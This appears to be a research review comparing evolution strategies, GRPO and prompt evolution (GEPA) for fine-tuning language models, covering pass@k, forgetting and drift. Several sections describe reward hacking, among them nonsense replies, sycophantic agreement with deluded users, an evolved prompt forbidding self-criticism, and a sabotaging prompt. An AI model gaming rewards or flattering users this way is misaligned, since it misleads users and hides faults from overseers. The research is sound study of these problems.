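In its developers' own tests, EGGROLL did better than GRPO in several direct comparisons. The tests used RWKV-7 models, which are recurrent and keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far. A Transformer stores information about every earlier token, which takes up memory that could hold more copies of the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model on a single graphics processor, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23% in the same time. Each figure comes from three runs.

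EGGROLL could generate 1,024 replies at once on that processor, whereas GRPO could generate 64. Over the whole run, EGGROLL made 618 updates from about 630,000 replies, and GRPO made 915 from about 59,000. EGGROLL also outperformed GRPO on GSM8K with a seven-billion-parameter model, using about 24 times as many replies. A developer with fixed hardware and a deadline would reasonably prefer EGGROLL here. But these results do not show that it learns more from each reply, and some of its advantage comes from the choice of a recurrent model. When Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen Transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed similarly.

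Training a 14-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model for 12 hours on 32 processors raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME and from 11% to 13% on the HMMT, another contest. There was no GRPO run for comparison, because the Adam optimiser took too much memory.

### One attempt or many

These experiments mostly measured pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample n replies to each problem, count the c correct ones, and average

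1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the chance that k of the sampled replies, picked at random, are all wrong. With four replies, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs are all wrong, so pass@2 is 0.5.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@32 is almost 100%. If training teaches it to solve the first problem 90% of the time and never the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@32 falls to 50%. Studies of reinforcement learning have found this pattern, in which the original model can solve more problems than the trained one if given enough attempts.

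ES seems to avoid much of this loss. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning usually scored higher with one attempt per problem, the two methods were level at about two attempts, and ES scored higher with more. On harder mathematics, ES scored higher than reinforcement learning with any number of attempts above one in the comparisons they highlight, and the original model never overtook ES. For these harder problems, the team compared its own ES runs with public models that others had trained, so the training recipes differed in more than the optimiser. Hayes works in the same laboratory at Cognizant as Qiu.

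*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, by Yunpeng Ba, Zhi Zheng and colleagues, provides an independent check. They gave ES and GRPO the same total computation, which allowed ES 32 altered copies of the model for every eight replies per prompt that GRPO sampled. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks, including general knowledge and programming. They trained and tested a fourth, a small reasoning model, on harder mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

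| Model | Pass@1: before | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

On all four models, GRPO scored 1.2 to 3.0 points higher than ES with one attempt (pass@1), and ES scored 0.9 to 3.4 points higher than GRPO with 32 attempts (pass@32). These differences are small. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, training with ES barely changed pass@32 and lowered pass@1 by half a point.

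Perhaps ES preserves coverage simply because it changes the model's answers less. On GSM8K, the training task, GRPO raised the pass@1 of the two smaller models by 7.8 and 7.0 points, while ES raised it by only 2.9 and 3.9. A cleaner test would stop GRPO when its pass@1 matched that of ES and then compare pass@32. The GRPO objective that Ba and colleagues give also has no KL penalty, and adding one would probably have preserved some diversity.

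Hayes and colleagues answer the first objection. They counted the problems on three benchmarks that the seven-billion-parameter mathematics model gained or lost the ability to solve after training, apparently over many attempts at each problem. The model gained 84 and lost 24 with ES, and gained 52 and lost 106 with reinforcement learning. If ES had merely left the model alone, the model should have gained few problems.

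Pass@k can also reward lucky guesses. GPQA, one of Ba and colleagues' six tasks, consists of science questions with four possible answers. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 21.4% on it at one attempt, worse than random guessing, but 94.4% at 32 attempts. A model can improve such a score by varying its guesses, without knowing any more science. Without GPQA and the other multiple-choice test, ES still leads GRPO at 32 attempts by 1 to 3 points on all three models, so guessing does not account for the whole effect.

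Voting is a stricter test, because scattered wrong guesses rarely win a vote. When Hayes and colleagues took the most common of k answers as the model's final answer, ES again overtook reinforcement learning as k grew. On two of three benchmarks, the model trained by reinforcement learning had worse winning answers than the original model. It also tended to be confident when it was wrong. On more than a quarter of the problems it had lost, it gave almost the same wrong answer every time.

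Ba and colleagues offer a theory of why ES helps. Sampling once from each of several different models finds a correct answer at least as often as sampling the same number of times from one model with the same average success rate. If one model always solves a problem and another never does, trying each once always succeeds, whereas two tries from a model that succeeds half the time succeed 75% of the time. But ES discards its copies of the model after each step, and the developer keeps a single model. The proof that this model keeps the advantage assumes that the update preserves enough of the copies' combined success, which is not guaranteed.

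ES can also train for pass@k directly, because it needs only one score for each copy of the model, and that score can depend on a whole set of answers. Sarkar and colleagues did this with EGGROLL. Researchers have also adapted reinforcement learning to train for pass@k. Hayes and colleagues cite one such method, Vector Policy Optimization, which raises pass@k but lowers pass@1.

Coverage is valuable for software that can generate and check many candidate proofs or programs. Someone talking to an assistant normally reads one reply, so pass@1 is the better measure there. The evidence on tasks therefore slightly favours GRPO for directing everyday behaviour.

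### How far ES has been scaled

The 32-billion-parameter model of Hayes and colleagues is the largest in these direct comparisons. ESSA has run on a model with 72 billion parameters, but it evolves only a tiny number of values. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model with a trillion parameters. The results at 32 billion are encouraging, since the advantage in coverage did not disappear as models grew, but the *Ring-Zero* model is about thirty times larger.

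ES also uses a great many replies. In Qiu's Sudoku experiment, 32 copies of the model each answered 800 puzzles at each of 2,500 steps, so training it on four-row puzzles took 64 million replies. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that such runs take a long time for developers with few processors, and proposes several cooperating searches, each over part of the weights.

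The compute that ES needs may still fall considerably. In a 29-hour run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Kaya and Hashemi's faster scoring method completed about 523 updates, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. The extra updates raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 44.7% to 52.8%. EGGROLL was evidently still improving when its time ran out, so comparisons on a fixed budget may understate the accuracy ES can reach. Kaya and Hashemi did not run GRPO on the same model, so it is unclear whether the improved ES would outperform it.

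## Reward gaming and forgetting under evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO learn about equally well on mathematics and puzzles, so the case for directing behaviour with ES depends on its side effects. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less likely to exploit a flawed reward, but their evidence is one small experiment. They also argue that ES changes the model's original behaviour less. Several teams have tested this, and most found that ES disturbs unrelated abilities more than GRPO does, at least with the small populations that keep its compute requirements practical.

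### Training a model to be brief

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to answer questions more briefly. The reward depended only on length:

reward = −|characters in the reply − characters in the shortest correct answer|

The reward formula ignores whether an answer is correct, which makes it a convenient small example of a flawed reward. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest stored answer was "Red", so any three-letter reply, including "Cat", earned the full reward.

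They ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps. ES used 30 altered copies of the model, and GRPO sampled 30 replies to each prompt. They measured side effects by KL divergence from the original model. The table lists the settings whose average reward exceeded 0.85, with standard deviations after the ± sign. A reward of 1 means the length was perfect, and 0 means it was off by 2,000 characters.

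| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense replies in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

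With a weak KL penalty or none, some GRPO runs learned to reply with short strings of nonsense symbols. No ES run did, although ES had no KL penalty. The better ES setting also earned slightly more reward than the best GRPO setting, with about half the KL divergence. A stronger penalty stopped the reward hacking under GRPO too, so the advantage of ES here was that it didn't require a search for the right penalty. Lowering GRPO's learning rate could not replace the penalty, because at the lowest rates the model's replies hardly got shorter.

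ES was also more consistent. Qiu and colleagues put GRPO's standard deviation at 15.5 times that of ES, but this figure is the largest GRPO value in the table divided by the smallest ES value. With each method at its best setting, the ratio is about five.

This is weak evidence for a general resistance to reward hacking. The models trained on only two prompts, "Solve: 3+5=" and a question about whether penguins can fly, and were tested on eight others, such as one about the capital of France. Even if 31% of such ES runs ended in hacking, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in eight runs. The averages also exclude models that hacked the reward, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that didn't. This may be why KL divergence seems to rise as the penalty gets stronger. An independent replication would be useful, since the same team's first GRPO baselines on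 Countdown scored far below a more mature implementation.

### Averaging over nearby weights

Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to ES maximising the average reward of many models whose weights are scattered around the current ones. An exploit that works only at very particular weights adds little to that average, because most of the models miss it. Joel Lehman and colleagues had found something similar in 2018 with a network of about 167,000 weights. Networks trained with ES tolerated changes to their weights better than networks trained with a method that maximised the reward of a single network.

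Suppose the reward depends on one weight. An exploit gives a reward of 1.0 when the weight is within 0.01 of a certain value, and the reward just outside that strip is zero. Elsewhere, a wide plateau of honest behaviour gives a reward of 0.8. For a model in the middle of the strip, the average reward is the probability that normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ falls within ±0.01.

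| Noise σ | Average reward of the exploit | Average reward of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.0078 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The plateau beats this exploit only when the noise exceeds about 0.008. Qiu and colleagues used noise between 0.0005 and 0.0015, and the exploit would win easily at those levels.

Their argument is stronger for a real model, which has billions of weights. An exploit may depend on many directions in weight space at once, and too much noise in any one of them would break it. If the exploit tolerates noise of up to two standard deviations in each of 100 independent directions, a perturbed copy of the model keeps it with probability 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. Noise that looks small for any single weight can therefore destroy a delicate exploit. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba and colleagues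 also warn against very small noise, because ES then searches a narrow neighbourhood and may overfit the rewards it observes.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that the effect disappears if the noise is small enough. Noise added to d weights has a length of about σ√d. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as models grow, this length goes to zero and the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient of the reward at the current weights. Averaging over the noise then changes nothing, and ES would climb towards a narrow exploit just as gradient ascent does. The proof assumes that the reward is smooth in a small region around the current weights, that it does not grow too fast far from them, and that its slope stays bounded as d increases.

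Sarkar and colleagues also show that with more noise, when σ is proportional to 1/√d, changes in the reward's curvature still affect the update, however large the model. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even for some simple cubic functions.

For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and noise of 0.001 is 84 times larger. The theorem describes a trend as models grow, so no single model strictly belongs to one regime, but real runs appear to be well outside the range in which ES becomes gradient ascent. The Sudoku run by Dailey and colleagues supports this, because partway through training almost no altered copy beat the unaltered model. If the reward had been nearly linear across the altered copies, about half of them would have beaten it. So the averaging changes what ES maximises in practice, and probably makes ES less likely to settle on some narrow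 exploits.

But the exploits developers worry about most are probably broad. Pretraining data contains a great deal of flattery, so a pretrained model needs little training to produce it. Nearly every copy in the cloud can flatter, and a reward model that overrates flattery will overrate it in all of them. In terms of the example, flattery is a plateau worth 1.0 beside a plateau worth 0.8, and ES favours the higher one at any noise level. The same is true of padded or overconfident answers if the reward model overrates them.

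Qiu and colleagues also expect models trained with ES to withstand adversarial attacks and later fine-tuning better, because the solutions ES finds tolerate changes to the weights. If they are right, this tolerance would also protect bad behaviour, and a model that learned to flatter users under ES might be harder to correct.

A simpler explanation for the clean runs is that ES may never have come across the exploit. Qiu and colleagues note that GRPO's random choice of tokens raises the chance of sampling a hack. If a nonsense reply has a probability of 1%, 30 samples will include at least one 26% of the time, and GRPO can start to reinforce it. ES uses greedy decoding, so the nonsense appears only if the noise makes it the model's top choice. That would make ES slow to find rare exploits, but it would offer no protection against an exploit that is already the model's usual reply, and it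 would make rare good replies equally hard to find.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by starting ES from a model that has already learned a narrow exploit. Training should lead the model away from the exploit if ES avoids exploits because it averages over nearby weights, but the model should keep it if ES is merely slow to discover them.

### Damage to other abilities

The KL figures in the brevity experiment come from eight short questions, so they show little about how the model changed on other prompts. ES changes every weight, and a reward for brevity or solving puzzles does not measure most of a model's behaviour.

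Abdi and colleagues tested whether training with ES harms a model's other abilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, once with ES and once with GRPO, and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy had almost stopped improving by step 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's had. About 95% of the GRPO model's weights had changed by less than 0.000001, whereas most of the ES model's weights had changed by more than that. They called the result catastrophic forgetting and attributed it to the large, dense updates. Their evidence on forgetting comes from one model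 and one held-out test.

Their GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, which might have protected the older abilities. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed the penalty and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. ES also reduced accuracy on earlier tasks. In a single run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% after ES training on that task to 20.3% after training on three more. Under GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

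Hoy and colleagues also explain why ES moves so far. The sideways movement in each step adds up to a random walk in the many directions that hardly affect the reward. After T steps with step size α and N copies, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N

In their runs, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about four billion. The formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all the movement is noise.

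The walk continues after the model has stopped learning. Because of the z-scores, ES keeps taking steps of the usual length, while GRPO barely changes the model once its reward signal fades. This fits the HellaSwag curve, which kept falling long after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. It also suggests that stopping early would help. Hoy and colleagues found much less damage with 100 steps per task than with 300, though accuracy on the tasks themselves was somewhat lower.

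Most of the random movement does not harm the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues blended the final ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, the mixtures performed about as well as either model. On held-out tests, moving the weights in the ES direction lowered accuracy much as moving them in a random direction did. Moving them the same distance in GRPO's direction lowered accuracy more, but GRPO moves the weights only about a hundredth as far as ES does.

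### Drift, and how to limit it

The most detailed reply is *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, by Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, including Qiu (2026). They accept the random walk but dispute that the forgetting is "catastrophic". They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on six other tasks. In the run they illustrate, HellaSwag accuracy fell eight points over 300 steps and then returned to its original level. They conclude that abilities drift and can come back.

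They also found forgetting under GRPO. Training on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, sharply lowered the GRPO model's accuracy on GSM8K. ES still caused more forgetting on average. Across several models and two target tasks, the median change in other abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

A developer could not count on the recovery, however, because a random walk may drift back but nothing in the reward makes it do so. Over three runs, HellaSwag accuracy was still an average of 8.2 points below its starting level when training ended.

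Their remedies are more convincing than their argument about the word. Hoy's formula implies that more copies should shorten the walk, and they do. Schweighofer and colleagues also propose anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their original values θ₀ after each step:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

λ sets the strength of the pull. A second version pulls each weight back by a fixed amount instead of a proportion. The table shows changes in percentage points after training on Countdown, averaged over three runs.

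| Setting | Countdown | HellaSwag | MMLU-Pro | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −8.2 | −6.5 | −5.2 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| 30 copies, proportional pull | +43.8 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| 30 copies, fixed pull | +44.3 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −0.9 |

The arithmetic of a random walk explains much of this. With the step size of 0.0005 that Qiu and colleagues used on Countdown, the proportional pull (λ = 10) removes 0.5% of the accumulated drift at each step. Under that pull, a random walk never spreads much further than a free one does in 100 steps, which is about 45% of the distance a free one spreads in 500 steps. Raising the population from 30 to 128 should cut the distance to 48% of what it is with 30. Consistent with this, Schweighofer and colleagues found that the two remedies led to similar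 distances. The pull adds only 1–2% to the running time, whereas 128 copies need about four times as many evaluations as 30. However, the pull has to be tuned, because too strong a pull stops the model from learning the new task.

Even with these remedies, the ES models ended up more than ten times as far from their starting weights as the GRPO model, but their KL divergence on the other tasks was about the same as GRPO's. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor measure of damage, and Abdi's explanation based on update size is at best incomplete.

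In these measurements, Qiu's finding of low KL divergence held on Countdown itself, where every version of ES changed the model's output much less than GRPO did for the same accuracy. On tasks outside the training, ES with 30 copies changed it more than GRPO did, which a developer who checked only the trained task would miss. Hoy and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on mathematics and measured the shift in answers about chemistry. The median KL divergence over three runs was 0.31 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO.

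Ba and colleagues reach the most favourable conclusion about ES. The weights of their ES models had moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of their GRPO models. After training, they reset every ES weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less to its original value, which undid between 78% and 93% of the changes, depending on the model, but preserved most of the gain on the target task. The largest remaining changes were mainly in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A developer could perhaps trim an ES model in this way before releasing it. However, the test does not show how the small changes affect behaviour that the target task does not measure.

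Ba and colleagues also found that ES did little harm on tasks outside the training, lowering average accuracy by at most about half a point on any of their four models. They suspect that Abdi's model had overfitted its 200 training problems. But overfitting cannot be the full explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 problems and nearly eliminated the damage just by adding copies.

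ES with 30 copies seems to add random drift that lowers scores on some abilities by a few points in some runs. Developers can limit this drift with little effort if they know about it.

### Refusals, honesty and confidence

Habits a model learned in earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty, matter more for directing behaviour than arithmetic and general knowledge do. A Countdown reward does not measure these habits, so the random walk can disturb them.

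Qiu and colleagues predict the opposite. They reason that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails because ES is less prone to reward hacking, and that training for ethical behaviour may also be easier. They base this prediction on the brevity experiment and Lehman's work with small networks. But a model can also lose its guardrails through drift, without any reward hacking, and the results on forgetting suggest this could happen with ES.

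None of the experiments above measured refusals or honesty. Schweighofer and colleagues used only tasks with checkable answers and left alignment and safety to future work. Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (June 2026) described the effect of fine-tuning on safety-relevant behaviour as the next phase of the laboratory's research. The closest thing to a behavioural test so far is IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. In the four-task experiment of Hoy and colleagues, IFEval accuracy rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that gets better at following instructions can also become more likely to follow harmful ones.

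These experiments also did not look for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The averaging over nearby weights in ES gives no obvious protection against this, because a broad change of character could survive small changes to the weights and so occupy a plateau rather than a narrow strip.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, may suit ES better. It is measured across many answers, so a developer could reward it directly with ES, as with pass@k. Qiu and colleagues propose training on internal measures of confidence such as semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. Their laboratory also lists "metacognitive alignment", roughly, training models to assess their own knowledge accurately, among its next steps.

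Qiu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could not use such internal measures, because sampling different tokens leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. Reinforcement learning can still reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, one reply at a time. If a model states a confidence c and is right with probability p, a penalty of (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one is lowest on average when c = p. A model that is right 70% of the time therefore does best by stating 70%, whichever optimiser trains it.

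## Evolving prompts and merged models

Evolution strategies (ES) change a model's weights, but evolution can also search over things that are smaller and easier to inspect, such as the written instructions a model receives or the proportions in which to mix several trained models. Neither method is strictly neuroevolution, because prompt evolution leaves the network unchanged and merging only recombines weights that ordinary training has already produced.

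### How GEPA evolves a prompt

*GEPA*, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that improves a prompt by having a second language model read about the prompt's failures. The method needs a starting prompt, which can be a single line, and a set of scored examples. It uses some examples to find improvements and the rest to compare candidate prompts. Each round has four steps.

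1. Pick a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run the model with that prompt on a small batch of examples. Record its replies, their scores and any text the scorer produces, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Show these records to the second model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on all the comparison examples.

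When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison examples.

In step 1, GEPA sometimes picks a prompt other than the best one. Suppose prompt A solves comparison problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every problem. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of problems on which each has the top score. A greedy search would revise A every time and never build on whatever lets B solve problem 4. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the greedy one.

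ES varies the weights at random and learns only from scores, whereas GEPA uses a model to revise the prompt based on what went wrong. An error message can identify a fault that a score of zero cannot. GEPA also cannot cause forgetting, because deleting the prompt restores the original model exactly.

### Prompts against weight updates

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task.

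| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
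| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks with far fewer runs. But GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA in 24,000 runs, so it may have been a weak baseline, as it was in the first Countdown comparison with ES. GRPO trained low-rank adapters here, though Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when it trained all the weights.

In the later paper *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including Agrawal, make the more cautious claim that changing the prompt alone typically cannot match the gains available from changing the weights. They alternated GEPA with reinforcement learning, then tested the evolved prompts and the trained weights separately and together. On a hard version of HoVer, the prompts alone reached 10.6%, the weights alone 11.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, nearly all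 of the gain came from the weights. At the same reward, the combined method also kept the model closer to its starting point than reinforcement learning alone did, with up to 70% less KL divergence. Putting some of what a model learns into text may therefore reduce side effects even when the weights must also change.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) independently tested GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. They attribute the DeepSeek gain mainly to complete, correctly formatted answers. GEPA did not help either model on HotpotQA. This version of the task supplied the documents with the question, which left less for a better prompt to improve than in Agrawal's version, where the system had to search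 for them.

Picking the best of many prompts also creates illusory gains. If GEPA compares k candidates on n examples and none is really better than the starting prompt, the winner will still appear better by roughly

(s/√n) · √(2 ln k)

where s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between the two prompts. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues had s = 18.1 points, n = 100 and k = 9, which gives 3.8 points. GEPA's apparent gain was only 1.3 points, and it vanished on new questions.

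### Reading the exploit in the prompt

Prompt evolution is attractive for directing behaviour mainly because people can read the prompts it produces. Biddulph calls this "legible learning" in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), a summary of research with Carroll. If a flawed reward teaches a model to cheat, the instruction to cheat should appear in the prompt, where a developer can find and delete it.

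Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested this in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards.

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer if there is one and otherwise to the correct answer.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users who ask about a delusional idea. Notes from past conversations show whether each user trusts AI uncritically. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
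- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, followed by a list of reasons why the links might be invalid. The grader reads that list, so honest self-criticism can lower the score.

One study used GEPA to evolve prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 writing the revisions. For comparison, it trained the same model by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For each test case in which a model had exploited the reward, a judge model, GPT-5, then checked whether the text available to a monitor described the exploit. That text was the evolved prompt in the GEPA runs and the model's written reasoning in the reinforcement learning runs. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels.

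When models hacked often, the judge found the exploit more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning. For example, one Word Chain prompt told the model to call every link valid and "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." In that environment, the judge found the exploit in only 1% of the reasoning from models that hacked more than 60% of the time. For Targeted Sycophancy, the figure was 45% among the models that hacked most, though Biddulph and Carroll estimate that a stronger judge would have put it at about 75%.

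The comparison favours prompts in two ways. The researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the exploits need not appear in its written reasoning. More complex exploits, such as those in programming tasks, often do appear there. The researchers also told the prompt-writing model to look for exploits in three of their four versions of GEPA, because it otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them.

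This instruction made little difference on Hinted MMLU, but without it, only one run in each of the other two environments produced prompts that caused hacking more than 60% of the time. In the Word Chain run, the judge found the exploit in 32% of cases, compared with 93% for equally effective prompts from runs with the instruction. The 32% figure is still far better than 1%, but it comes from a single run. It suggests that evolved prompts are less explicit about exploits when nobody has asked for them. Asking for exploits makes sense when a developer wants to find flaws in a reward before using it for training.

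### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll next had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that encouraged the exploit. Gemini stood in for a human editor, who could easily read a whole prompt. In all three environments, the edits reduced hacking and raised the true reward, which is the score the researchers would have been content to optimise. They give exact figures for Word Chain.

| Prompt | True reward | Replies that hack |
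|---|---|---|
| As evolved | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited, with the exploit described to the editor | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited, with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

We can use these figures to check whether editing kept the legitimate skill. The true reward in Word Chain is the average of a score for chain quality and a score for genuine self-criticism. A reply counts as hacking when it lacks self-criticism, so the self-criticism score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 when the editor knew the exploit. The quality score must therefore have been about 0.25 before the edit and 0.23 after it, which means the model built chains about as well as before and was more honest about their weaknesses.

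The general definition failed because the editor did not classify an instruction to leave out criticism as cheating. Its input did not include the user's request for criticism. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Whether a gain is legitimate depends on the true reward, which can also be flawed. One edited Targeted Sycophancy prompt told the model to answer any spiritual or existential question by denying that there was scientific evidence and recommending professional help. This matches the researchers' scoring criteria, but they say that maximising those criteria would be undesirable in practice. A developer can at least see the problem by reading the prompt.

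### A prompt as a summary of a trained model

GEPA usually achieved less reward than reinforcement learning, so it could miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. Biddulph and Carroll therefore trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning and showed its replies and scores to the model writing the prompts. This raised the final reward by 0.18 on Word Chain. The effects in the other two environments were small and could easily be due to chance. Including the teacher's reasoning did not significantly help in any environment.

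A developer could use this method to get a readable summary of what reinforcement learning has taught a model. But the summary would describe instructions that make another copy of the model behave similarly, and the trained model may produce the same replies in a different way. The summary would also leave out any behaviour that the prompt failed to reproduce.

### What a prompt can carry, and what it hides

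In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning. A prompt holds a limited amount of information, and it works only if the model follows it. On one type of hint in Hinted MMLU, the evolved prompts told the model to repeat an earlier wrong answer, while the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer. The model often followed the user. With one such prompt, removing the user's instruction raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

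A prompt has one advantage over written reasoning as evidence. Because the weights are fixed, any systematic change in behaviour must come from the prompt, whereas a model's reasoning may have little to do with its answer. But someone who reads the prompt may not predict its effect. Biddulph and Carroll found that an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led the model to endorse users' delusions, although the instruction did not mention agreeing with anyone.

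Agrawal and colleagues produced a more extreme case by running GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered scores. Few readers would have guessed the resulting prompt's effect from its text, which contained instructions for formatting the answer and trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10% because the model usually ended its reply with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

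An evolved prompt may also fail to mention bad habits that the model already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so there was no selection pressure for an instruction against self-criticism. Researchers therefore need to read the prompt and also test the model with and without the suspicious passages. Shorter prompts make this easier, and Biddulph and Carroll could often cut theirs by more than half while keeping at least 95% of the reward and the description of the exploit.

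### Evolving a mixture of models

Model merging combines the weights of several models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting the base weights from those of model k gives its task vector τₖ, the list of changes that fine-tuning made. The merged model is

θ = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

where each λ sets how strongly to apply one model's changes. Simple mixtures often work badly because one model may have raised a weight that another lowered. Existing remedies discard some of each model's changes and settle disagreements about direction by keeping only the changes that agree with the overall trend. People usually chose the settings by intuition.

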